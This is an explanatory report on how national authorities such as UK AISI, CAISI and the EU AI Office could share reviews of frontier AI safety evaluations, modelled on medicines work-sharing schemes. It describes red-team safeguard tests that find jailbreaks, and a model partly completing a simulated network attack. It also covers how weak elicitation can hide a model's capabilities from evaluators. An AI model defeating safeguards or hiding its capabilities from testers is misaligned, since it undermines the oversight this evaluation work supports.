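# Dividing the review of frontier AI safety evaluations among national authorities

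## What does it mean to divide a review between authorities?

Frontier AI safety evaluations test whether the most capable AI models could help cause serious harm, and how well the protections around those models work. Developers run these tests on their own models, and several governments now have public bodies that run them too or judge the developers' results. These bodies include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. Here, "authority" means any such body, whether or not the law gives it power over a developer. Two or more authorities often examine the same model within the same few weeks. Dividing the review would mean that each does part of the work and uses the others' findings, as some medicines regulators already do, while still deciding for its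 own country.

### What the tests measure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In autumn 2026, frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because the frontier moves, an authority needs a working rule for choosing what to test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes choosing systems that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough predictor. The institute admitted that this could miss other risky systems. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) also used computing power,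 and defined frontier training runs as those larger than any before them, which then meant about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm, or help someone do it, in a field such as cyberattack or biology. One example is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on this task ten times. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

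A safeguard evaluation tests the measures meant to prevent misuse. AISI's testers, for instance, measure how long they need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's protections. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that safeguards were improving but that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. Capability and safeguard tests may need different set-ups for the same model. In the Kimi comparison, AISI and CAISI ran the US models with safeguards disabled to see the most those models could do, whereas a safeguard test needs the protections switched on.

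Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while tuning the model on the tasks later used to score it can make it look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much from a model as a determined attacker might, and that the science was too young for evaluations to certify that a model is safe. Someone therefore still has to judge how strong the evidence from an evaluation is.

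### From a test to a decision

Four steps lead from a model to a government's response: running a test, reporting it, assessing the report, and deciding what follows. Neither everyday language nor professional vocabulary clearly distinguishes them. AI researchers call the test itself an evaluation, while the World Health Organization (WHO), in its guidance for medicines regulators, defines an assessment as "any evaluation conducted for a regulatory function". This refers to an expert's judgment of evidence, usually supplied by the manufacturer.

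Running a test means choosing the tasks, eliciting the model's abilities and scoring the output. Reporting means writing down what the testers did and found, in enough detail for someone else to use. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), says informed decisions require good reporting. A score of 17 steps out of 32 is little use to a reader who does not know how many attempts the model had or how much computing power it could use.

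Assessing risk is a separate skill from running tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, explains how to select, run and debug automated tests but does not cover how to interpret the results. To get from a score to a risk, an assessor needs an account of how harm would come about: who would use the model, for what, and what obstacles they face now. For example, the Kimi K3 page reports the result that the model completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The page's conclusion that the model can therefore attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network, is an assessment. UK AISI and CAISI qualified that assessment because the simulation has no active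 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The decision follows, and may be to allow a release, restrict it, require changes, or do nothing. Belfield sketched a regime in which developers share their own safety tests, bodies such as AISI add independent ones, and a regulator then decides whether to authorise deployment. Few authorities have that power today, but the order of steps is the same where an authority can only issue a warning.

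To see which steps can be shared, suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron in four weeks, and three countries want to examine it. Authority A has a good simulated network, so it runs the cyberattack tests. Heron completes an average of 26 of the 32 steps, and completes all of them in three attempts out of ten. Authority B has biologists, who compare novices using Heron with novices using a search engine and find little difference. Authority C attacks the safeguards and gets past them after eleven hours. Each authority writes a report with its elicitation methods, budgets and raw scores, and all three read every report. They then agree on an assessment: Heron could break into a small, badly defended network once it has a foothold, it adds little for a novice in biology, and a skilled person can defeat its safeguards in about eleven hours.

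That assessment does not depend on which country reads it, and none of the three governments disputes its findings, but they respond differently. Country A, whose hospitals run on old and poorly maintained networks, requires the developer to limit Heron's hacking abilities to vetted users for three months. Country B allows the release because it judges that its security firms will gain more from the model than its criminals will. Authority C has no say over releases, so its government only warns the electricity companies.

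The line between assessment and decision is less clear than the Heron case suggests, because some of the assessment has to happen at home. WHO expects a medicines regulator that uses a foreign assessment to confirm that it applies in its own country, where the diseases, the other medicines in use or the climate in which a drug must stay stable may be different. An AI authority would have similar questions about language, local computer systems and local threats. If Authority C tested the safeguards only in English, its results would be less informative for a country where most people will use Heron in Kiswahili.

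### Work-sharing, reliance and recognition

Medicines regulators have agreed terms for the ways one authority can use another's work. The standard definitions come from WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), and medical device regulators have adopted them with small changes.

In work-sharing, authorities in two or more jurisdictions "share activities to accomplish a specific regulatory task". In WHO's main example, a company submits the same application to several regulators at once, which may divide its parts (quality, non-clinical data, clinical data) among themselves. The regulators can merge their questions to the company into one list, and each then makes its own decision.

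Reliance means that an authority "gives significant weight to assessments performed by another" authority or trusted institution when making its own decision. The relying authority remains, in WHO's words, "independent, responsible and accountable" for that decision.

Recognition means accepting another authority's decision without further assessment. It should be based on evidence that the other authority's requirements are sufficient to meet one's own, and it usually needs binding legal provisions.

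These definitions overlap. WHO calls recognition a special, more formal kind of reliance and work-sharing a mutual form of reliance. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), also lists both as types of reliance. In its narrower sense, reliance falls between work-sharing and recognition. WHO ranks its own pathways by how much assessment the authority still does, and joint assessment and work-sharing rank highest. At the other end is mutual recognition, which WHO's *Covid-19 vaccines*, a manual on safety surveillance, equates with "full reliance". The table orders the three from the least independence given up to the most.

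| Arrangement | What the authority takes from others | What it still does itself | In the case of Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-sharing | Tests and assessments of some parts | Its own part, the joint discussion, the decision | A covers cyberattack, B biology, C safeguards |
| Reliance | An assessment it had no hand in | A check that the assessment applies at home, the decision | A fourth country reads the joint assessment and decides |
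| Recognition | The decision | A check that the product is the same | A fifth country adopts A's three-month limit as its own |

An authority can also recognise another's test results without adopting its decision. Mutual recognition of test results is one aim of the European network of official medicines laboratories, for example. An AI authority could likewise accept another's score for a model on a cyberattack test without repeating the test, then assess the score and decide for itself. It would give up much less control than if it adopted the foreign decision. Under every arrangement, though, WHO wants the relying authority to verify that the product it is reviewing is the one the other authority examined, which is harder when a developer keeps changing its model.

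### The case for dividing the work

Qualified evaluators are scarce. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that the first wave of AI safety institutes concentrated standing capacity in a small number of high-income countries. In 2023, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* had already listed limited diversity of evaluators and poor allocation of effort among the field's weaknesses. The most informative tests, which compare people working with and without a model, take so much time and careful design that the AI Security Institute called it impractical to run them in every field of concern. If two authorities assign their biologists to the same model, some other risk may go untested.

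Developers have their own reason to want a common review, since each authority may otherwise ask for access, documents and staff time, and may put nearly the same questions in a different form. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping national regimes. For medicines, WHO lists "a common review and a single set of questions" among the benefits of joint assessment to industry. In AI, the burden on developers has so far been mostly predicted rather than measured.

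Dividing a review by subject can also save time. In the scheme that the AI Security Institute described in 2024, quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, a round with more manual work takes another one to two weeks, and the deepest tests can take several more weeks. A model that triggers every round could occupy one evaluator for over a month, and an authority with pre-release access may not have a month. Authorities that split the subjects can work in parallel, but this doesn't shorten any single study, such as a trial with human volunteers.

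WHO argues more broadly that relying on others' work frees an authority for tasks that only it can do. For AI, those might include checking how a model behaves in the national language or whether it could exploit a known weakness in the country's power grid.

### The case against

Duplicated tests are also independent checks, and dividing the work removes some of them. Suppose any one evaluator has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous capability through weak elicitation. If two authorities test separately and their errors are unrelated, both miss it one time in 25. If one tests on behalf of both, the chance is still one in five, and a miss wrongly reassures both governments. The real loss is probably smaller than this hypothetical example suggests, because evaluators who use the same public test sets and software tend to make the same mistakes. But the AI Security Institute saw "immense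 and compound value" in approaching the problem from several angles, and Axios reported in *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) that the EU's approach emphasises multiple independent verifications rather than relying only on companies' own assessments.

Dividing a review also requires every partner to have access to the model, and access is unequal. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US testers had examined them, according to a Politico story cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, though it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. A month later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that Washington had dropped the request. The British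 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that testing of the latest models was under way, but added, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". It is therefore risky to give a whole subject to a partner that can lose access in the middle of a review.

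Inequality also persists in joint projects. Adan and colleagues traced the roles of ten member institutes in three international testing exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for one exercise, but neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any of the three. The records do not show whether the two countries chose this.

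Kenya's choice of tasks suggests another objection, that governments worry about different things. A lead authority concerned mainly with bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure may produce an excellent assessment that doesn't cover mobile-phone fraud. State evaluators can also use secret information about threats to their own country, which they may be unable to include in a report for others.

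Governments also fear losing their authority to decide. In the medical-device field, APACMed (2026), an industry association, recorded worries that reliance may dilute national decision-making, even though the frameworks expressly leave final responsibility with each regulator. An authority that keeps the legal right to reject a partner's finding may still, after years without running a biology test, have nobody on its staff who could say what is wrong with it. WHO says that countries that rely on others' reviews of medicines still need a capable regulator at home and should use reliance to build that capacity.

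## How do medicines regulators share a review and still decide separately?

Medicines regulators have two established ways of reviewing the same product together. In the Access Consortium, the agencies of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom divide the evidence about a medicine among themselves and check each other's work. In Project Orbis, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) coordinates parallel reviews of cancer drugs by several countries. In both, each country decides for itself whether to approve the medicine.

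The consortium existed for years before it shared a review. According to *Access Consortium*, a page from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the other four agencies founded it in 2007 and the UK joined in October 2020. The members began with generic medicines, which are copies of existing drugs. They set out their method in *Operational procedures for the Generic Medicines Work-Sharing Initiative* (2016) and revised it in October 2017 after a first application. Geraci, Smith and colleagues report in *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium* (2024) that a pilot for new medicines followed in 2018 and that the scheme had led to 25 approvals by June 2023. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, put the number at 60 by the end of 2023.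 The larger figure may count each country's approval separately, but there is no single public list to check it against.

### Expression of interest and division of labour

Suppose a company wants to sell a new kidney medicine in Australia, Canada and Switzerland. Under the Access Consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021, last revised in June 2025), the company sends each agency an expression of interest at least three months before it files. In this form, the company names the countries, chooses a standard or priority review, which must be the same in every country, states whether it wants 30 or 60 days to answer questions, and lists any differences in the evidence each country will receive.

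The agencies then discuss whether the application suits a joint review. They exclude provisional and conditional approvals, in which a regulator lets a medicine onto the market before the evidence is complete. They may also prefer an easier route when another regulator has already reviewed the medicine, since there is less reason to divide the work. Drawing on experience as a consultant to drug companies, Rocha (2024) writes in *The Evolution of Access* that the Australian and Singaporean regulators have turned down joint reviews of medicines already on sale in the EU and used reliance or similar pathways instead.

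If the agencies go ahead, they negotiate who reviews what. *Access Consortium*, a set of questions and answers from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), says the division depends on available staff, timing and the details of the application, so it varies by medicine. In this example, Australia takes the manufacturing data, Switzerland the animal studies and Canada the clinical trials. About a month before filing, the agencies confirm that they will take part and give the company an evaluation plan with dates.

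### The Common Technical Document

The agencies can split the work this way because the dossier, the body of evidence that the company submits, has the same structure in all three countries. It follows the Common Technical Document, a format that regulators and drug companies agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation. The dossier has five modules:

| Module | Contents | Who reviews it for a new medicine | Who reviews it for a generic |
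|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National forms, proposed labelling and product information | Each agency, for its own country | Each agency, for its own country |
| 2 | Summaries and overviews of the evidence in Modules 3 to 5 | Usually each agency | One reference agency |
| 3 | Quality: what the medicine consists of, how the company makes it, how pure and stable it is | One agency | The same reference agency |
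| 4 | Non-clinical studies: laboratory and animal tests, including toxicology | One agency, often a different one | The same reference agency |
| 5 | Clinical studies: trials in people | One agency, often a different one | The same reference agency |

Modules 3, 4 and 5 are divided by profession. A chemist can judge whether a factory makes the same tablet every time without knowing whether the clinical trial had enough patients. Each agency can therefore give a whole module to one team and expect a report that makes sense by itself. Because the numbering is the same everywhere, an Australian reviewer can also find the data behind a Canadian question about a section of Module 3. Most of what differs between countries is in Module 1, which each agency reviews alone. Evaluations of AI models have no equivalent dossier.

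The common format helps only if the contents also match. The consortium expects the company to submit the same data in Modules 2 to 5 to every agency, and a large enough difference between submissions can rule out a joint review. Skerritt and colleagues report that some members demand much more manufacturing data than others. Companies sometimes respond by leaving a country out of the joint application or by avoiding the consortium.

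Some questions also involve more than one module. If the Australian chemists find an impurity in the kidney medicine, the consortium asks the agency reviewing the non-clinical data, here Switzerland's, to judge whether it is toxic. Different kinds of specialists assess bioavailability, the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream, in different agencies, so the members decide case by case who will review it.

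### Second reading and questions

When the company files, each agency checks that the application meets its own legal requirements. The agencies aim to accept it on the same date, which becomes day 0. Each agency then has 90 days to review the module it leads and write an assessment report and a list of questions for the company. It applies its own national guidelines, so Swiss reviewers do not have to learn how Canadian reviewers would judge an animal study.

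On day 90 the agencies exchange reports and have 25 days to review each other's work, a step that the Access Consortium calls peer review. This is too short for a second full review, since the reports took 90 days to write. A peer reviewer can consult the original data, suggest further questions and discuss disagreements with the lead reviewer by teleconference. If its own country has requirements that the lead reviewer did not consider, it also evaluates those points.

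The agencies spend five more days merging their questions into one list. Most questions are common to all, and the company sends the same answers to every agency. Questions that matter to only one country carry a prefix, such as A for Australia or CH for Switzerland. Each agency shares only its own reports with the company, so the company cannot get the Swiss report from Canada.

After the company replies, the lead reviewers assess the answers and the second readers check those assessments. The agencies can send a second list of questions if something is still unclear. If they cannot agree on how to interpret the data, any agency can ask for more information and review it further.

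Formal work-sharing ends before any agency decides. Each agency then consults its expert committee if necessary, settles the wording of the label and announces its own decision. An approval or refusal in one country does not affect the decision, or its date, in another. Canada's regulator could approve the kidney medicine for all adults while Switzerland's limits it to patients with severe disease, even though both have read the same three reports.

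Rocha describes a medicine that two members of the consortium reviewed separately. One approved it on condition that the company later supply missing information about impurities. The other stopped its review until the data existed, and its approval came 18 months late. Rocha thinks a joint review would probably have led the two to agree on a condition, though nobody can test that for a single case.

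### The timetable and its stopped clocks

The standard timetable counts both calendar days and days on a working clock. The working clock stops while the company prepares its answers, because most agencies have deadlines that should not expire while they wait for the company. Where the table gives two calendar-day figures, the first applies to a company that chose 30 days for its first answers and the second to one that chose 60.

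| Calendar day | Working clock | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| −45 to −30 | Not started | The company files and the agencies screen the application |
| 0 | 0 | The agencies accept the application and begin assessment |
| 90 | 90 | Lead reviewers exchange reports; second reading begins |
| 120 | 120 | The company receives the consolidated questions; the clock stops |
| 150 or 180 | 120 | The company answers; the clock restarts |
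| 175 or 205 | 145 | Lead reviewers exchange reports on the answers |
| 195 or 225 | 165 | The agencies finish their reports or send a second list; if they do, the clock stops |
| 210 or 240 | 165 | The company answers the second list; the clock restarts |
| 225 or 255 | 180 | Formal work-sharing ends |
| About 300 | Varies | The agencies make separate decisions, the UK up to 45 days earlier |

Fixed dates matter more in a divided review than in an ordinary one, because no agency can begin its second reading until the others have finished their first reports, and the company cannot receive a merged list of questions until the slowest agency has contributed. The members therefore agree on the plan in advance and choose dates that let each meet its own legal deadlines. Canada's clock keeps running while the company answers. The consortium says Canada is the only member whose clock does not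 stop, but FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* says Switzerland's does not stop either, so "review time" figures from different countries may not measure the same thing.

The company must also file a complete dossier at the start and may not supply its data in instalments. Reviewers may still send "rolling questions" during the assessment, especially in priority reviews.

The dates often slip. Geraci and colleagues analysed a 2022 survey that five industry associations sent to the local branches of drug companies. Of the 41 branches that had used the scheme for new medicines, 27 said the agencies had kept to the process and its milestones, and 14 said they had not. Reasons for the delays included rolling questions and unexpected extra rounds. A newer priority pathway aims for decisions by day 180 but asks companies to express interest six months before filing. Even for medicines,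 the procedure can take too long. Skerritt and colleagues note that the members exchanged information on COVID-19 vaccines and drugs during the pandemic but judged work-sharing too slow to use.

### Generic medicines: one lead for everything

For generics, the Access Consortium divides the work differently. One reference agency normally reviews Modules 2 to 5 by itself. The others, called concerned agencies, act as second readers and review only their own Module 1 in full. The regulators choose the reference agency, though the company may suggest one. They modelled the arrangement on the EU's decentralised procedure.

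A single lead suits generics because the task is narrower. The active ingredient is already known, so the main questions are whether the copy is well made and whether it is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the drug to the body in the same way as the original. One team can answer both, and splitting the dossier would add coordination without adding much expertise. The reference agency has 60 days to write its first report, and the others have 25 days to check it. National decisions can begin 170 to 200 days after acceptance if one list of questions is enough, and a second list adds 35 days. The drawback is that every country depends on the same lead reviewer for all the shared evidence.

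The members tested the idea with the generics manufacturer Teva. DIA Global Forum's *Sharing the Regulatory Workload* describes the purpose as working through the practical problems of using one assessment for several national decisions. One problem was that a bioequivalence study compares the generic with the original medicine bought in a particular country, and another country may doubt that its own version is the same. All the members now accept foreign comparison products in some circumstances, but on different terms. Canada, for example, requires the foreign and Canadian versions to have the same formulation and to come from the same company or corporate group. A company can often run one study for several countries, but it has to justify its choice of comparison product separately in each.

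### Membership and confidentiality

The Access Consortium's *Terms of Reference* (2023) describe a group of "like-minded, medium-sized" regulators with equal status. The agency heads steer the group, try to reach consensus, and take turns as chair for six months each. A member may opt out of any activity in the work plan, for instance one that its domestic system cannot accommodate, and can leave the consortium with six months' written notice. These terms make joining less of a commitment, but they also prevent members from counting on one another to take a share of every review.

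The consortium has strict admission criteria. A candidate needs a regulatory framework and scientific capacity similar to the members', and it must already carry out full assessments of its own against international standards rather than rely mainly on other regulators. Its reports must be in English and its assessors proficient in it, because second reading is impossible otherwise. All the existing heads must agree, after weighing the benefit of another member against the added complexity, and only one member can join at a time. The consortium has no observers, although Skerritt and colleagues recommend allowing them, and its membership has not grown since 2020.

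Companies submit trade secrets, such as manufacturing methods, so the agencies need legal permission to show each other the files. According to the TGA, they exchange information under bilateral confidentiality agreements and memoranda of understanding. They keep the documents on a secure platform that only authorised staff can open. Under the terms of reference, each member must treat what it receives as non-public unless told otherwise. The TGA also says that all members receive the information, including those to which the company did not apply.

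Project Orbis also relies on confidentiality agreements between regulators, but it adds permission from the company, which signs an authorisation letter for each application and each foreign agency involved. According to FDA's *Project Orbis*, the letter names the product and allows FDA to share "any data or information" about the application. A later application to extend the drug's use needs a new letter. If the company also signs letters for countries that are not taking part, FDA can send its reviews to those countries' regulators with very few redactions. Without such permission, unredacted FDA reports are hard to obtain. Skerritt and colleagues give this as one reason regulators elsewhere mainly rely on the EU's assessments.

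### Project Orbis: parallel reviews with one coordinator

The FDA's cancer centre started Project Orbis in May 2019 with Australia and Canada. Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK have since joined. Each agency conducts its own review on its own timetable, rather than taking a share of the dossier, and can see what the others are finding.

FDA chooses the applications, on the recommendation of its own reviewers or at a company's request. It looks for drugs with high clinical impact that should generally qualify for its faster "priority" review. It then asks the partner agencies whether they want to take part. During the review, the agencies hold regular calls and FDA shares its data analyses. Agencies normally show each other their questions before sending them to the company, which reduces duplication, although the company may still receive questions from several agencies.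 FDA can approve the drug while the company is still answering other countries' questions.

How much the agencies can work together depends on when the company files with each one. MHRA's *Project Orbis* distinguishes three types of submission. In Type A, the partner receives the application within about a month of FDA, so the two can review it together from the start and may decide at nearly the same time. In Type B, the application arrives later, so the reviews may overlap but the decisions will not coincide. In Type C, FDA has typically already decided and sends the partner its completed review. Skerritt and colleagues report that Type C is the most common overall, which makes much of Project Orbis closer to reliance on FDA's review than to joint review.

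Tukysa, a breast cancer drug, shows how nearly simultaneous the programme's reviews can be. In *Meeting report*, a record of a meeting on faster drug reviews, a panellist describes how the manufacturer, Seagen, applied to the US, Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland within 30 days. FDA approved the drug in April 2020, four months after filing, and the other countries approved it within the next four months. Simultaneous decisions can still differ. In FDA's first Orbis review, the US, Australia and Canada approved a treatment together, but Canada approved it for a slightly different use.

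*Project Orbis* (de Claro, Spillman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the participating regulators received 60 applications from 16 projects and issued 38 approvals in the first year, from June 2019 to June 2020. There were more applications than projects because a company files the same drug in several countries. The 22 applications without an approval were not necessarily refused, since some would have arrived too late for a decision that year. The median gap between filing with FDA and filing with a partner was 0.6 months. Median time to approval was 4.2 months at FDA and 4.4 months among the partners. Those medians cover only applications that regulators had already approved, which biases them towards faster reviews.

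### Did sharing make reviews faster?

The most detailed comparison comes from the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic. In *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps*, Zosso-Pavic and colleagues (2024) compared 31 cancer drug applications that Swissmedic received through Orbis in 2020 and 2021 with 41 received in the ordinary way. Companies filed the Orbis applications in Switzerland a median of 33 days after filing with the FDA, compared with 168 days for the others. Swissmedic's median review time was 235.5 days for Orbis applications and 314 days for the others. Both differences were statistically significant.

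Selection is a bigger problem for this comparison than chance. FDA selects Orbis drugs because they look important, and important drugs tend to move faster anyway. *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs* (Jenei, Gentilini and colleagues, 2024) found that 74 of the 81 drug approvals that went through Orbis by November 2023 had priority review at FDA. A company with such a drug has reason to file quickly abroad, and a foreign regulator has reason to review it ahead of others. Comparing the Swiss medians therefore cannot separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of choosing urgent drugs. A fairer test would match each Orbis drug with an ordinary application of similar urgency.

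The comparison of decisions also covers only 26 of the 31 Orbis applications. If Swissmedic was still reviewing the other five at the cut-off in June 2022, the Orbis median may leave out some of the slowest cases. *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* reports that the agency cut its approval times by more than 120 days between 2019 and 2021, but this general improvement is less likely to explain the whole difference because both groups of applications date from the same two years.

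Results from other agencies are mixed. Skerritt and colleagues, whose affiliations include the drug company Eli Lilly, collected figures on both programmes. The table shows the difference in median days between Access and other new medicines, and between Orbis and other cancer drugs. A minus sign means the programme was faster.

| Agency | Access: delay in filing after the first regulator | Access: review time | Orbis: delay in filing after FDA | Orbis: review time |
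|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −374 | −27 | −395 | +23 |
| Canada | −272 | −5 | −165 | −77 |
| Singapore | −347 | −86 | −39 | −94 |
| Switzerland | −257 | −102 | −233 | −120 |
| Brazil | Not a member | Not a member | −90 | +50 |
| Israel | Not a member | Not a member | −75 | +2 |

The largest and most consistent gain is that companies apply sooner. They applied to Access members 68 to 93 days after applying to the first regulator, usually the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for medicines outside the scheme. Part of the difference arises because a joint application has to reach the participating agencies together. The gain still matters to patients in smaller markets if the scheme persuades companies to apply there sooner. It would be much smaller for AI developers, who usually release a model in many countries at about the same time.

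It is less certain that sharing saves time in the review itself. Three of the six Orbis partners took longer to review Orbis drugs than other cancer drugs, and Access saved Canada only five days. *Is Canada Moving towards a More Agile Regulatory Approval and Reimbursement Process* found a median of 277 days for Orbis reviews and 279 for all cancer drugs with conditional approval. These two groups overlap too much to show whether Orbis made reviews faster, because nearly all the conditional approvals after June 2021 were themselves Orbis reviews.

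A shared review could also save work without saving time. Of the 41 company branches with experience of Access, 25 reported fewer questions overall, but only five said an Access application took fewer local resources than a national one. Fourteen said it saved resources for the global company. Skerritt and colleagues write that regulators save resources too, but give no figure.

### Agreement and the quality of assessment

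Swissmedic and FDA reached the same decision on 21 of 26 Orbis applications (81%), compared with 31 of 41 other applications (76%). Zosso-Pavic and colleagues interpret this as an increase in agreement, but the difference is small enough to be chance, since one more disagreement would have lowered the Orbis rate to 77%. Eleven of the 15 disagreements across both groups concerned new uses for existing drugs. Within Orbis, the agencies shared the same evidence and discussed it for months, but still differed over trials without a control group, immature survival data and subgroups of patients who did not seem to benefit.

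The disagreements are some evidence that the Swiss decisions remained independent. Swissmedic approved 20 of the 26 Orbis applications, about the same share as outside the programme, even though FDA has far more specialists. In an interview published by FDA, Richard Pazdur, who led its cancer centre, said that smaller agencies lack FDA's teams for particular cancers and can use Orbis to consult them. This could improve a small agency's assessment, but could also make it less willing to question FDA's view. An agreement rate cannot show which has happened, since agencies that talk throughout a review can agree because they are both right or because they share a mistake.

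Researchers could test whether sharing improves assessments by giving the same dossier to a separate team that has not seen the joint reports and counting the problems each side finds. They could also follow medicines after approval and compare how often regulators withdraw them or add serious warnings. Zosso-Pavic and colleagues measured dates and verdicts instead. Skerritt and colleagues list the alignment of safety warnings between countries as a subject for future study. Most of the favourable evidence also comes from participants. De Claro works for the FDA, and according to Swissmedic's *Project Orbis* (2024), experts from the agency and doctors from Geneva University Hospital carried out the Swiss study.

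Jenei and colleagues compared the benefits of Orbis drugs with those of other cancer drugs that FDA approved in the same period. Where trials reported overall survival, the median gain was 4.1 months for Orbis drugs and 2.7 months for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway*, a Canadian paper, cites a more recent study that did find greater benefit among Orbis drugs. Jenei and colleagues also criticised FDA for not explaining clearly how it chooses drugs for the programme, which makes any comparison with other drugs harder to interpret. In England, approval was often not enough to get a drug to patients. The body that advises on public funding recommended only six of the 15 Orbis drugs it had reviewed.

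## Who reviews frontier AI models now, and what can each authority decide?

Developers can release frontier AI models in the EU, the US and the UK without a regulator's approval, so a government that objects to a model has to act against it, persuade the developer, or use a power in some other law. The authorities that test models differ widely in which of these they can do. Medicine regulators, by contrast, each decide whether a medicine can be sold in their own country, even when they share a review.

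### European Union

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This category includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, unless the developer shows that it should be excluded. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

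Most of these companies follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show some other way that it meets them.

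The EU AI Act sets out the European Commission's main powers in three articles. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for misleading or incomplete answers.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows the Commission to demand the model's weights (the numbers that make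 up a trained model), its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging where necessary, so that the company cannot watch the tests. Institutes that rely on developers' voluntary cooperation have to negotiate for each of these.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

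So far, the AI Office has preferred dialogue to formal enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with developers as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

The European Commission nevertheless used Article 91 to request information from companies within a month of gaining the power to enforce the rules. Accounts of these first requests differ. Mätzler, writing as a representative of developers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and says that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. But according to TVN24's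 *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that about 20 companies were asked about copyright and about 10 about safety. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed requests to more than 30 companies altogether, so Mondaq's figure probably covers both subjects. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

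The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how external evaluations should be done, because the models had become so advanced that they were increasingly hard to assess.

The right to demand documents is less useful if developers decide what goes into them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code of Practice leaves too much of this to the companies. Her clearest example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test doesn't show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is cautious because it makes the model look more capable, and disclosed that it had done so. But a developer that counted refusals as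 failures would report a lower score for the same behaviour. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments, so that it can compare their choices.

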